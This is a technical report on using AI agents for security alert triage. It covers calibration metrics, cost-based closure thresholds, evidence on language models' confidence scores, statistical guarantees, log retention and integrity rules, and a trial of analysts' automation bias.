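A score is well calibrated if verdicts with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time, verdicts with 60% confidence about 60% of the time, and so on. To compute the expected calibration error (ECE), researchers sort the verdicts into groups with similar scores, usually ten, and average the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nᵢ ÷ N) × |aᵢ − cᵢ|

Here nᵢ is the number of verdicts in group i, N is the total number of verdicts, aᵢ is the share of the group's verdicts that were right, and cᵢ is the group's average confidence. The result ranges from 0 (perfect) to 1.

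The Brier score is the average squared difference between each score and what happened:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (pⱼ − yⱼ)²

Here pⱼ is the confidence in verdict j, and yⱼ is 1 if the verdict was right and 0 if it was wrong. A lower value is again better.

Suppose an agent gives ten verdicts, five with 90% confidence and five with 60%:

| Confidence | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Sum of squared differences |
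|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4 of 5 | 80% | 0.10 | 4 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.81 = 0.85 |
| 60% | 2 of 5 | 40% | 0.20 | 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36 = 1.40 |

The ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.15. The Brier score is (0.85 + 1.40) ÷ 10 = 0.225.

The agent was right in six of the ten cases. If we replaced all its scores with 60%, the ECE would fall to zero, but the scores would no longer help anyone choose which verdicts to recheck. The Brier score would rise only slightly, to 0.24. The loss is clearer in the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right verdict has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. The original scores have an AUROC of 0.71, while the identical ones have 0.5, the same as chance.

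This problem is worse in a SOC because attacks are rare. If 0.5% of alerts are attacks, an agent that closed every alert unread with 99.5% confidence would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.005, which both look excellent. A team should therefore ask a vendor how well calibrated the scores are overall and also whether attack alerts receive different scores from harmless ones.

### Setting the threshold from costs

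Suppose a review costs $25, which is half an hour of an analyst's time at $50 an hour, and a missed attack costs $50,000. If the chance that an alert belongs to an attack is p, closing it costs p × $50,000 on average. Closing is cheaper than reviewing only if

p × $50,000 < $25, or p < 0.0005

The team should close the alert only if the chance of an attack is below 0.05%, or one in 2,000. Even a perfectly calibrated confidence of 95% falls far short of this:

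| Confidence that the alert is harmless | Chance of attack | Average loss from closing it |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | $2,500 |
| 99% | 1% | $500 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | $50 |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | $25 |

When a model is 95% confident that an alert is harmless, the expected cost of closing it is a hundred times the cost of reviewing it. If 0.5% of all alerts are attacks, an alert with a 5% chance of being an attack is ten times as likely to be one as the average alert. The confidence required to close an alert falls between 99% and 100%, so a model that answers in whole percentages can't express it.

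*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) uses a slightly different formula that counts a review as a cost only if the alert turns out to be harmless. The threshold is then the cost of a false alarm divided by the sum of the two costs. For costs of $25 and $50,000, this also comes to 0.05%.

The $50,000 should be the expected loss from wrongly closing this particular alert. It should be lower if other alerts would probably expose the same attack, and higher if the alert concerns a payroll server. The calculation assumes that the reviewer would recognise the attack. If reviewers catch only half of attacks, a review prevents half of the loss on average, and the threshold doubles to 0.1%.

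Some teams may not want to accept any misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. *REFINE* (2026) describes a system for dismissing alerts at a large organisation. The system aims for the highest possible accuracy while keeping recall at exactly 1, so no gain in accuracy can justify a miss. A team can check recall on past alerts, but a perfect record doesn't rule out future misses.

A published accuracy figure can't be compared directly with the limit, because it depends on the base rate, the share of alerts that are attacks. Of the alerts that AIDA closed in its main test, 0.7% were attacks, or 14 times the limit. But 18% of all alerts in that test were attacks. With the same error rates and a base rate of 0.5%, about 0.016% of its closures would be attacks, well within the limit. Even then, the figure would be an average over all closures, and the rate for some kinds of alert could be far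 higher.

Chowdhury and Tanvir tested their formula in a simulation, with each record in a standard set of labelled network connections standing in for an alert. They used two conventional classifiers and no language model. A miss cost ten times as much as a false alarm, which put the threshold for escalating at 9.1%. They compared this with escalating at 50%, a common default:

| Classifier and rule | Missed attacks | False alarms |
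|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 |
| Logistic regression, 9.1% after fitting | 2,286 | 20,396 |
| Random forest, 50% | 27,400 | 12,034 |
| Random forest, 9.1% after fitting | 77 | 18,007 |

The study calibrated the scores and lowered the threshold at the same time, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from calibration. Any classifier will miss fewer attacks if it escalates at a lower score. The study also tested only cost ratios between 5:1 and 20:1, far below the 2,000:1 in the example above. Higher ratios push the threshold closer to zero, where a small error in the scores matters more.

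### How good are language models' scores?

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, compared stated confidence with token probabilities on 1,000 multiple-choice trivia questions. They tested GPT-4o and three open-weight models, and used another 1,000 questions to fit the scores. The ranges below cover the four models:

| Score | ECE | AUROC |
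|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.16–0.27 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Stated confidence after fitting | 0.005–0.032 | 0.53–0.60 |
| Token probability after fitting | 0.03–0.11 | 0.63–0.75 |

After fitting, the stated confidence scores had almost no calibration error but were still barely better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. A vendor could truthfully advertise such a score as well calibrated, even though it would be almost useless for choosing which alerts to close. Token probabilities did better but still ranked a wrong answer above a right one at least a quarter of the time.

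A model's high stated confidence in closing an alert may mean mainly that it would stand by the closure if asked again. Kumaran asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, then asked them later whether to show the answer to a user or withhold it. In nearly every test of four models, the rating predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. After Kumaran removed the part of the rating that token probabilities could explain, the remainder still predicted the choice but was close to chance at predicting correctness. Four reasoning models, including Gemini Flash 3 preview and Kimi K2 Think, showed the same general pattern.

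Some models hardly vary their confidence ratings. On one set of exam questions, Gemma 4 31B gave a confidence of 100 more than 98% of the time, although none of the four models tested answered half of the questions correctly. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models (3 to 9 billion parameters) give ratings close to the maximum more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage.

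The closest evidence to security work comes from programming. In *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026) had three models write 36,000 short programs and tested whether each one worked and resisted attack. Only 12–15% of GPT-4o-mini's programs passed, and the expected calibration error (ECE) of its stated confidence was 0.46–0.48. About a third of all its programs failed even though the model had rated them at least 80% likely to be secure.

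Part of that error arises because Siddiq and colleagues told the model to assume that the program worked, but counted every program that didn't work as insecure. Elsewhere, the paper gives 0.40–0.43 for what seems to be the same measure. Still, the models were overconfident by a wide margin, and GPT-4o-mini's error rose to about 0.70 when it had to repair flaws in whole software projects.

Token probabilities did even worse than stated confidence here, with an ECE of about 0.80. Kumaran and colleagues found the opposite, probably because the probabilities measured different things. In a multiple-choice test they apply to the answer itself, while in a program they measure how predictable each piece of code is, and insecure code can be very predictable. One of the study's scores had almost no calibration error, but only because it was the share of 20 attempts at each task that had passed the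 tests. A SOC couldn't compute that score for a new alert without already knowing the right answer.

These are mostly older models, and none of the tests involved alerts. Newer models aren't obviously better. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (Wang, Deng and Yang, 2026) tested models including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 14 kinds of social science measurement and found that their stated confidence matched their accuracy poorly. In one case, discarding the low-confidence results changed the conclusions of the later statistical analysis. A SOC that reports only on its high-confidence verdicts could mislead itself in the same way.

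The way a team asks for the score also affects it. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as their own than when it came from the user. For some wrong answers, confidence was near zero when the answer was attributed to the user and as high as 60% when it was attributed to the model. Asking about a verdict as though somebody else had proposed it may therefore produce a less overconfident score. Discussion between agents can raise confidence even when the answer is wrong. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), stated confidence rose by about 10 points, to about 90%, during discussions that ended in a wrong answer, and by about 6 points in those that ended in a right one.

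### Closing some alerts and passing on the rest

A confidence score can be useful even if it doesn't work for every alert. In selective prediction, a system decides only the cases whose scores pass a threshold and leaves the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong. If an agent closes 6,000 of 10,000 alerts and three of the closed alerts are attacks, its coverage is 60% and its selective risk is 0.05%. Analysts still have to review the other 4,000 alerts, which takes about 2,000 hours at half an hour each.

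Raising the threshold always lowers coverage, but it lowers risk only if right verdicts tend to score higher than wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o the option of not answering and told it to be careful. It declined to answer 57% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest was only 69%, compared with 64% when it had to answer everything. A SOC with a score like that would send more than half of its alerts to analysts, and its automated verdicts on the rest would be only slightly more accurate.

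Training a separate model to predict which answers are right can work better than filtering by the original model's fitted confidence. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared the two methods using Qwen3-14B on trivia questions. The trained selector raised the share of questions answered from 20% to 31% and cut the error rate among them from 23% to 14.5%. On another set of similar trivia questions, however, the selector's probabilities were no longer reliable, and it scored worse than a system that never answered, under a rule that penalised wrong answers.

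A method that takes less computation is to ask the model whether its own answer is correct and read the probability of the word "True". Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested this on five small open-weight models. With Qwen-7B, the AUROC on one set of difficult questions rose to 0.89, from 0.56 for a score based on the probability of the answer. On questions designed around common misconceptions, it rose only from 0.59 to 0.67. With one smaller model, it fell from 0.56 to 0.36, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. A team can't know which result to expect until it has tested its own model on its own alerts.

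### Scores from prover–verifier deliberation

Scores can also come from an argument between two models. In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) call their version prover–verifier deliberation. One model, the prover, chooses an answer and supports it with three to five claims that can be checked separately. A second model, the verifier, accepts the case, rejects it or challenges the weakest claim. If challenged, the prover has to defend the claim and may change its answer. An answer counts as high-confidence only if the verifier accepts it and the prover never changed it.

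On graduate-level science questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, 77% of answers met this standard. Of those, 84.2% were right, about 30 percentage points higher than for the remaining answers. With GPT-5.4 and a smaller version of the same model, only 43% of answers met the standard, but 97.6% of those were right. The Claude pair needed about three model calls per question, so the method takes fairly little compute.

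A verifier's acceptance is a useful signal only if the verifier is competent in the subject. On a harder exam, acceptance by some weaker pairs no longer indicated accuracy, and in some cases accepted answers were less accurate than rejected ones. A verifier without information about how a company's network normally behaves could fail in the same way. Triage has an advantage over exam questions because a program can check many of the claims against the logs.

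Acceptance isn't a probability. Even 97.6% accuracy means a 2.4% error rate, nearly 50 times the limit in the cost example. A team would still have to find out how many of its own accepted closures were attacks.

### A threshold with a statistical guarantee

Past results can mislead if there are too few of them. An agent that closed 200 alerts without a miss has an observed error rate of zero, but its true rate could easily be 1%. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a method that allows for this. Applied to closing alerts, it would work as follows:

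1. The team collects past alerts with known outcomes and runs the agent on them, without using them to adjust the agent.
2. Before looking at the results, it writes down a list of possible thresholds.
3. For each threshold, it counts the alerts that the agent would have closed and the attacks among them.
4. From these counts, it calculates an upper limit on the true error rate at a chosen level of certainty, such as 95%.
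5. It picks the threshold that closes the most alerts while keeping this upper limit within the acceptable risk. If no threshold qualifies, the agent may not close alerts by itself.

The method works with any kind of score. The guarantee holds even when the score is poor, but the agent can then close few alerts or none.

Measuring a rare error takes a lot of data. If an agent closes n past alerts without a miss, the upper limit on its miss rate at 95% confidence is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). To bring that limit down to 0.05%, the team needs 5,990 closures with no misses, or about 9,500 with one. These figures apply to a single threshold chosen in advance. If the team wants to pick the best of ten thresholds, each has to pass a stricter test, which requires about 10,600 closures without a miss. At $25 a review, even 5,990 labels cost about $150,000, as much as three missed attacks. A large SOC can spread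 that cost over many later closures, but a small one may never recover it.

Those labels also have to be right. If the analyst who labelled a past alert overlooked the attack, the calculation counts a miss as a correct closure.

The guarantee holds on average across all closures, not for each kind of alert. At a limit of 0.05%, an agent that closes 100,000 alerts could miss 50 attacks, and all 50 could use the same technique. A team can set separate thresholds for phishing, logins and malware, but it needs enough labelled alerts of each kind.

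Conformal prediction, a related method, produces a set of possible verdicts that contains the right one with a chosen probability. An alert with only "harmless" in its set could be closed, and one with both verdicts would go to a person. But the usual guarantee applies to all alerts together, so where attacks are rare, a system could meet it by putting only "harmless" in every set, and miss every attack. Dong and Shinnou's method instead limits the error rate among the accepted verdicts, which is much closer to what a SOC needs.

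### When the guarantee lapses

Both methods assume that past and future cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of arrival would have been equally likely. The agent must also stay the same, because if the provider updates its model, the old results come from a different system. The alerts also change when the company installs new software, edits a detection rule or moves its staff to another login service.

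Attackers break the assumption on purpose. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) points out that attackers can influence the size, duration and other features of their network traffic. An attacker who could see the model's score after each attempt reduced the share of cases in which the predicted set contained the right answer by up to 19 percentage points. Most intruders can't see these scores, but they can try techniques that are missing from the past alerts. The team can't infer from a threshold set on familiar types of attack how often the agent will wrongly close alerts about new ones.

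It is also hard to tell how much a change in the data has weakened the guarantee. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines eight supply-chain prediction tasks during the first months of COVID-19. Although all eight went through the same upheaval, the share of cases covered by the guarantee fell by less than 1 percentage point in some tasks and by more than 70 in others. Standard tests detected a change in the data for every task, but their results had little relation to how far coverage fell. Detecting a change is a good reason to stop closing alerts automatically until someone has checked recent cases, but a small reading doesn't justify continuing.

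A team should therefore record which model, instructions and detection rules it used to set a threshold, and return closure decisions to analysts when any of them changes. Until it has enough new labels, the team can still use the score to escalate alerts when the agent is unsure. This needs no guarantee, since the worst result of a bad score is an unnecessary review.

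## Why keep the raw data, and for how long?

A team needs correctly labelled past alerts to set a confidence threshold, and it can recheck those labels only if it still has the raw data. It also needs the raw data to re-examine a closed alert that later looks suspicious. Most organisations can reasonably keep ordinary logs for about a year and the evidence behind each finding for longer. Keeping every record forever costs too much and creates security and privacy risks.

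### What gets lost on the way to a summary

Suppose a mail server makes a record each time a program opens a message. By the time an analyst reads the AI's report, most of the detail may have gone, as in this invented example:

| Stage | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Raw record | Exact time, user, network address, program identifier, message identifier, session identifier | Anything the server did not record |
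| Parsed fields in the SIEM | Time, user, network address, action ("mail read") | The program, message and session identifiers |
| AI summary | "The user read email from a familiar address during working hours" | The address, the exact times and the number of messages |

A parser is software that splits a record into named fields. Its programmer has to guess which fields will matter, and may drop the others. The model then leaves out more and adds an interpretation, such as the word "familiar".

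Many sets of records could lead to the same summary. The summary above would fit a user reading their own mail, but it would also fit a thief who had taken over the user's session from a nearby address. Nobody can tell these apart from the summary alone, however many models reread it. If the first model misread the address, its summary contains the mistake and may still be consistent.

O'Reilly's *Derived Data*, part of a book on data systems, distinguishes a system of record, which holds the authoritative version of the data, from derived data, which is anything that software produces from it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) applies this distinction to AI in its Logging Reference Architecture, published in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *CISA’s logging guidance works beyond government*, CISA classes AI outputs as derived data and wants agencies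 to preserve the link between each output and the original record. It also warns against using the SIEM as the system of record, because processing data as it arrives can remove detail from what may be the only lasting copy.

Engineers can normally rebuild lost derived data from its source. They can't count on rebuilding an AI's finding, because the model may answer differently next time or its provider may have withdrawn it. A team therefore needs to store both the finding and the records behind it.

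### A theft that only one log exposed

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) describes how the group used a stolen Microsoft signing key to forge the tokens that prove a user has logged in, so the mail system treated the hackers as legitimate users.

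The State Department discovered the theft. Its SOC had written a detection rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", for a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records access to individual items in a mailbox. The SOC noticed anomalies on 15 June, and the rule raised several alerts on 16 June. The rule had produced false positives before, and the activity could have passed for normal, but the analysts investigated and contacted Microsoft the same day.

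The identifier of the program opening the mail exposed the theft, because that program didn't normally access mailboxes at the department. CISA and the FBI wrote in *Enhanced Monitoring to Detect APT Activity Targeting Outlook Online* (2023) that they knew of no other audit log that would have detected the activity. The department had this log only because it paid for a premium licence. A customer on a cheaper licence had nothing comparable to search, so a better analyst or AI model would have made little difference. The theft could also have gone unnoticed if a parser had discarded the program identifier. Microsoft has since extended the log to customers with standard licences.

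Missing records also held back the investigation. Microsoft dated the start of the theft to 15 May, but the Board heard that it may have begun earlier, because logs were normally kept for only 30 days. Microsoft lacked the logs to establish how or when the group had stolen the key, although it assigned teams to investigate 46 hypotheses.

In a September 2023 post, Microsoft said the most probable explanation was that a system crash had left the key in a crash dump (a saved copy of a program's memory) that the intruders could have reached. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it didn't correct the post until March 2024. An AI agent can write an equally plausible account of an incident, and a team can't test that account without the records.

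### What the model reads and what the team stores

A security team can keep raw data without having a model read it. Much of a raw log is repetitive, so Anand and colleagues tested whether a shorter version would be enough. They reduced their system logs to short lines, each giving a subject (such as a program), an action and the object it acted on. One five-minute Windows recording shrank from 1,229,728 lines to 5,198.

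They compared the two formats on the lab scenarios recorded on Linux, where the raw logs were small enough for the models. In each cell below, the first F1 score is for compact logs and the second for raw logs:

| Model | Triage | Finding moves between computers | Finding ways to keep access | Finding data theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0 / 1.00 | 0 / 0 | 0.80 / 0.57 | 0.55 / 0.62 |
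| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.40 / 0 | 0.67 / 0.60 | 0.50 / 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.00 / 0.80 | 1.00 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.33 | 0.33 / 0.29 |
| GPT-5 | 0.67 / 0.80 | 0 / 0 | 0.57 / 0.50 | 0.73 / 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.25 / 0.46 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.47 / 1.00 | 0.35 / 0.57 |

Llama 4 Maverick did better with compact logs on all four tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with raw logs on three tasks and equally well with either format on the fourth. In triage, Gemini caught all three attacks in both formats, but it flagged 18 of 21 harmless chunks of compact log and only 7 of 32 harmless chunks of raw log. The other models had mixed results.

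The samples are tiny. The test of moves between computers included only one attack, so every 0 in that column comes from a single missed event. The chunks were also 400 lines long for compact logs but 1,000 for raw ones. A team can't use these scores to choose a format for its own model, but they are a good reason to test both.

Only one of the models' 75 false positives on these scenarios occurred in both formats, so running a disputed alert again in the other format might expose a false alarm. Nobody has tested whether it would also expose missed attacks.

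A team can try both formats only if it has kept the raw logs, because software can turn raw logs into compact ones but can't reverse the process. Anand and colleagues couldn't include the public OpTC dataset in their comparison because it contains only processed records. A SOC that stores only the format that works best with its current model will have the same problem when it changes models.

### What to keep with each finding

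A team sometimes has to reopen an alert because of outside news. In March 2023, attackers put malicious code into an update of 3CX's desktop phone program. Some customers' security products raised alerts about a week before security companies publicly identified the attack. The update came from the real supplier with a valid digital signature, and 3CX and some of its customers first took the alerts for false positives. In *Faster Isn't the Same as Right*, Vuksan (2026) uses the case to argue that fast AI verdicts need stronger evidence.

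A program that checked the cited records at the time could have confirmed the signature and the supplier, but closing the alert would still have been wrong. Once the news broke, each team needed to know which computers had run the update and what they had contacted since. A ticket containing only "false positive, trusted supplier" would not have helped them answer either question.

To re-examine an AI's finding, a team needs these items:

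| What to keep | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The original records and their identifiers | Checking what happened |
| Every search, with its time range, status and results | Checking whether the agent looked in the right place |
| Answers from outside services, such as file reputations | Seeing what the agent knew at the time |
| The versions of the model, prompt, tools and detection rule | Finding other alerts that the same fault may have affected |
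| The full output, with the evidence it cited | Seeing what the analyst read |
| The human decision, with the name, time and reason | Separating the analyst's mistakes from the AI's |

Search results belong on the list because the same search may return something different later. Delayed records arrive, old ones expire, and a reputation service may change its rating of a file. AIDA's ledger already holds the searches and their results, but a complete file also needs the versions and the human decision. With the versions recorded, a team that discovers one prompt version led the agent to close alerts wrongly can find every alert closed under it.

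CISA's document has a similar list for AI systems in general. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, reports that the list covers user prompts, the system's standing instructions, the model's origin and outputs, and the agent's decisions and actions. US agencies also have to work out which of these count as official records. Graham (2026), in *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records*, reports that the National Archives' August guidance offers no single rule.

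A file like this mostly contains what the agent looked at, so it is useful for checking the agent's claims but much less useful for finding an attack the agent never searched for. An analyst who suspects the agent missed an attack also needs the surrounding logs, including records that seemed irrelevant when the agent closed the alert.

### Showing that the records are intact

Intruders may alter or delete logs to hide what they did, and administrators can damage logs by accident. A team can detect changes with a hash, the same kind of string that analysts use to identify malicious files. If even one character of a file changes, its hash changes too. The team computes a hash when it collects the file, stores the hash somewhere else, and compares it with a newly computed one when it needs the file as evidence.

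Separate hashes won't show that somebody has deleted both a record and its hash. A hash chain solves this by including the previous hash in each new one:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ means joining the two, and H is the hash function. If someone removes or edits record 500, every hash from that point on will fail to match. Someone who can rewrite the whole chain could still forge a consistent one or cut off the latest records, so the team should regularly copy the newest hash to a system with different administrators.

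A matching hash shows that a record hasn't changed since the team hashed it. The record may still be false, because an intruder who already controlled the computer could have written it. A team that hashes its logs only after parsing them also can't detect what the parser changed or dropped.

Write-once storage prevents changes instead of detecting them. Nobody, not even an administrator, can alter or delete a file until a set date. This protects evidence from an intruder with a stolen administrator password, but it also prevents staff from removing a password or medical detail that should never have been in the log.

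Investigators also need accurate clocks to put events from different systems in order. On the university network from the first section, devices take turns using the same address, so a clock that is ten minutes slow could lead an agent to blame the wrong laptop. Even small errors create extra work. In the OpTC dataset, the official attack timeline often differed from the logs by several seconds, so three of the AuditBench researchers had to match events by hand, using details such as process numbers, file names and network addresses.

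A chain of custody records who collected, moved or opened a piece of evidence, and when. George Mason University's *ITS Logging Standards* requires administrators to send logs to a central store in near real time because courts may need them. Sending them quickly also leaves an intruder less time to erase the only copy. An AI agent should have read-only access to the store.

None of this helps with records that never reach the store. For more than two weeks in September 2024, a bug in one of Microsoft's internal monitoring programs stopped some log data from uploading, leaving customers of several products, including its Sentinel SIEM, with gaps in their security logs. A hash chain that began at the central store would have verified without error, because it would have covered only the records that arrived. The volume check described earlier may catch such a gap, and a team can also number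 records at the source and look for missing numbers. The team should then mark the gap in the SIEM, so that an agent searching that period gets a warning with its empty result.

### What the rules require

OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), a memo from the White House budget office, has required US civilian agencies since 22 May 2026 to keep logs searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. Analysts and detection rules can use searchable data immediately, but someone may first have to move retrievable data out of an archive. The memo also requires synchronised clocks, and agencies must hash their logs regularly to reach the "Advanced" level, which is due in July 2027.

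The memo replaced OMB's *M-21-31* (2021), which required 12 months of active storage followed by 18 months of cold storage. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) reports that 20 of 23 agencies missed the compliance deadline, according to the Government Accountability Office. OMB now says that keeping vast quantities of logs "without clear utility" was neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies.

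Separate rules on government records may require agencies to keep logs longer. PUPUWEB's *US National Archives Records Administration updates record retention rules* lists retention periods of 72 hours for full packet captures (complete copies of network traffic) and 30 months for security event logs. The 30 months match the total in the old memo. OMB's new memo leaves records schedules in force, so an agency should check the current schedule before deleting anything after a year.

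Outside government, the most specific of the common rules is PCI DSS, the payment-card industry's security standard. The US standards body NIST has published a 
revision of its log management guide, *SP 800-92r1*, as a public draft. A group of national security agencies led by Australia's has published joint guidance, *Best Practices for Event Logging and Threat Detection*, which CISA recommends to organisations in general.

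| Rule or guidance | How long to keep logs | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OMB, 2026 memo | Searchable for 6 months, retrievable for 12 | In force for US civilian agencies |
| OMB, 2021 memo | 12 months active, then 18 months cold | Rescinded in May 2026 |
| US records schedule | 72 hours for packet captures, 30 months for event logs | Applies alongside the 2026 memo; agencies should check for changes |
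| PCI DSS | 12 months, with the latest 3 immediately available | Binding on businesses that handle card data |
| NIST log management guide | No single period | Advice; revision published as a draft |
| Joint international guidance | No single period; depends on risk | Advice |

Barmettler points out that under the US federal rule, an agency can reach the "Advanced" level with only three months of searchable logs, but the memo's baseline still requires six. Other organisations may be following outdated advice, because the *Logging Fact Sheet*, which a state regulator offers to financial institutions, recommends the 2021 memo as a guide to what logs should record.

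These periods are minimums, and some attacks stay hidden for longer. According to the joint guidance, organisations can take up to 18 months to discover an incident. In the email case, Microsoft suspects that the key theft was connected to an intrusion between April and August 2021, about two years before the State Department raised the alarm. Any logs of that intrusion would have expired by August 2022 under a 12-month policy, but a 30-month policy would have preserved them until the alarm, provided that Microsoft had recorded the relevant events.

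Default retention periods are often even shorter. Jackson, in *IT Log and Record Retention Requirements*, gives the example of a healthcare organisation that investigates an attack that began four months earlier and finds that its cloud provider's event history goes back only 90 days.

### What a year of logs costs

The systems of an organisation with about 2,000 employees might produce 2,300 log records a second, averaging 500 bytes each. That comes to about 100 gigabytes (GB) a day, or 36.5 terabytes (TB) a year.

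Tiered storage keeps recent logs on fast systems that analysts can search immediately and moves older ones to a cheap archive. Suppose searchable storage costs $0.30 per GB per month, including the computers that run the searches, and archive storage costs $0.01. Suppose also that searchable logs take up as much space as the originals, because the indexes cancel out the savings from compression, while archived logs shrink to a fifth. A copy of every log goes to the archive on the first day, except in the first plan:

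| Plan | Searchable | Archive | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months searchable, no archive | 36.5 TB | – | $131,400 |
| 6 months searchable, 12 months archived | 18.3 TB | 7.3 TB | $66,800 |
| 3 months searchable, 12 months archived | 9.0 TB | 7.3 TB | $33,300 |
| 6 months searchable, 30 months archived | 18.3 TB | 18.3 TB | $68,100 |

Searchable storage accounts for nearly all the cost. Extending the archive from 12 months to 30 adds about $1,300 a year, roughly the cost of 52 alert reviews at $25 each. Real prices vary widely, and many SIEM vendors charge for each gigabyte ingested, however long it is kept. Retrieving archived data may also cost extra and take hours. Even so, a team that wants to save money should usually shorten the searchable period before it deletes the archive.

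Tiered storage can mislead an agent. If the agent searches for a login from eight months ago and the SIEM holds only six months of data, the search returns nothing, even though the record is in the archive. The search tool should report that the date is outside the searchable period, and the agent should leave the question open until someone retrieves the data.

Full packet capture of network traffic averaging 200 megabits a second produces about 2.2 TB a day. Keeping 72 hours of it takes 6.5 TB, and keeping a year would take 788 TB, more than 20 times as much as the logs. Much of that traffic is encrypted, and an investigator without the keys could learn little from its contents. Keeping packets for a few days, and saving the relevant part when an alert arrives, is a much better use of money.

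### Why "always keep the raw data" goes too far

Raw logs may contain passwords that people typed into the wrong box, web addresses that work as login links, and details of employees' private lives. Slack's Critic agent once found a credential exposed in a command line, and an intruder with access to the same logs could have found it too. Keeping a file on an AI investigation can increase the risk, because it puts copies of sensitive records in a second store outside the SIEM, and sometimes with an AI provider.

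Privacy law also limits how long data can be kept. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation may keep personal data in identifiable form only for as long as its purpose requires. User names and network addresses often count as personal data. Security is a legitimate purpose, but a company would struggle to justify keeping every employee's browsing history for ten years in case it proved useful.

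Removing sensitive fields before storage reduces the risk but can destroy evidence. If the State Department had stripped program identifiers from its mailbox log, it would have lost the detail that exposed the theft. One compromise is to encrypt names and other personal fields with a separate key and delete the key when the retention period ends. The fields then become unreadable even in write-once storage, and the hashes still match because the stored file hasn't changed. A team should ask its lawyers whether this counts as deletion where it operates.

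The team can also set different limits for different data. It might delete packet captures after three days and ordinary logs after a year or more, but keep the evidence behind each finding for five years. At 100 alerts a day and one megabyte of evidence per alert, five years of evidence takes up about 180 GB, which would cost less than $2 a month in the archive above. When an alert turns out to be part of an attack, the team should suspend deletion for all logs from the affected systems, because the investigation will probably need records nobody has thought to look for yet.

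## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Keeping the raw data lets a person recheck an AI's finding, but people check less well once they have seen the AI's verdict. In a Microsoft trial, analysts who saw the AI label a malicious email harmless missed that email nearly three times as often as analysts who worked without AI. The tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it is called automation bias. There are several remedies, but the evidence for most is mixed, and the more promising ones take up much of the time the AI was meant to save.

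### Microsoft's phishing trial

Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, tested Microsoft's phishing agent, which resolves reported emails itself if it judges them harmless. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The trial recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company, and each classified 25 real emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

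| Group | Analysts | Order of the emails | AI's verdict and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Hidden |
| Informed | 56 | AI's "malicious" verdicts first | Shown |
| Blind | 59 | AI's "malicious" verdicts first | Hidden |

The agent had classified all 93 emails in the collection correctly, so Bono planted mistakes for the analysts to catch. To make a wrong "harmless" verdict, Bono reversed the verdict on a malicious email and attached an explanation suited to a harmless one. A fake Microsoft 365 message, for example, got the explanation from a genuine one. Each queue held 5 malicious and 20 harmless emails, and one email of each kind had a wrong verdict. The informed group learned beforehand that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and 95% of its "harmless" ones were right. The analysts' pay depended on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying a malicious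 email earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless one.

Bono calculated that the informed group would find up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group, assuming that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts see only the emails it flags. In the trial, analysts reviewed all 25 emails. About 83% of the gain came from removing harmless emails from the queue, and 17% from the agent's verdicts and explanations. If a fifth of emails are malicious and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%, which Bono says is close to Microsoft's internal measurements, the gain falls to 3.1 times.

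A team can find more malicious emails per minute and still find fewer in total. With the agent at 80%, analysts who reviewed only flagged emails would have caught 70% of the malicious ones, compared with 79% in the control group. After Bono adjusted for experience, the gap was 4 percentage points and not statistically significant, and Bono concludes that the agent sped up the work without reducing protection. But the trial was designed to test whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and an uncertain drop of 4 points doesn't establish that it did.

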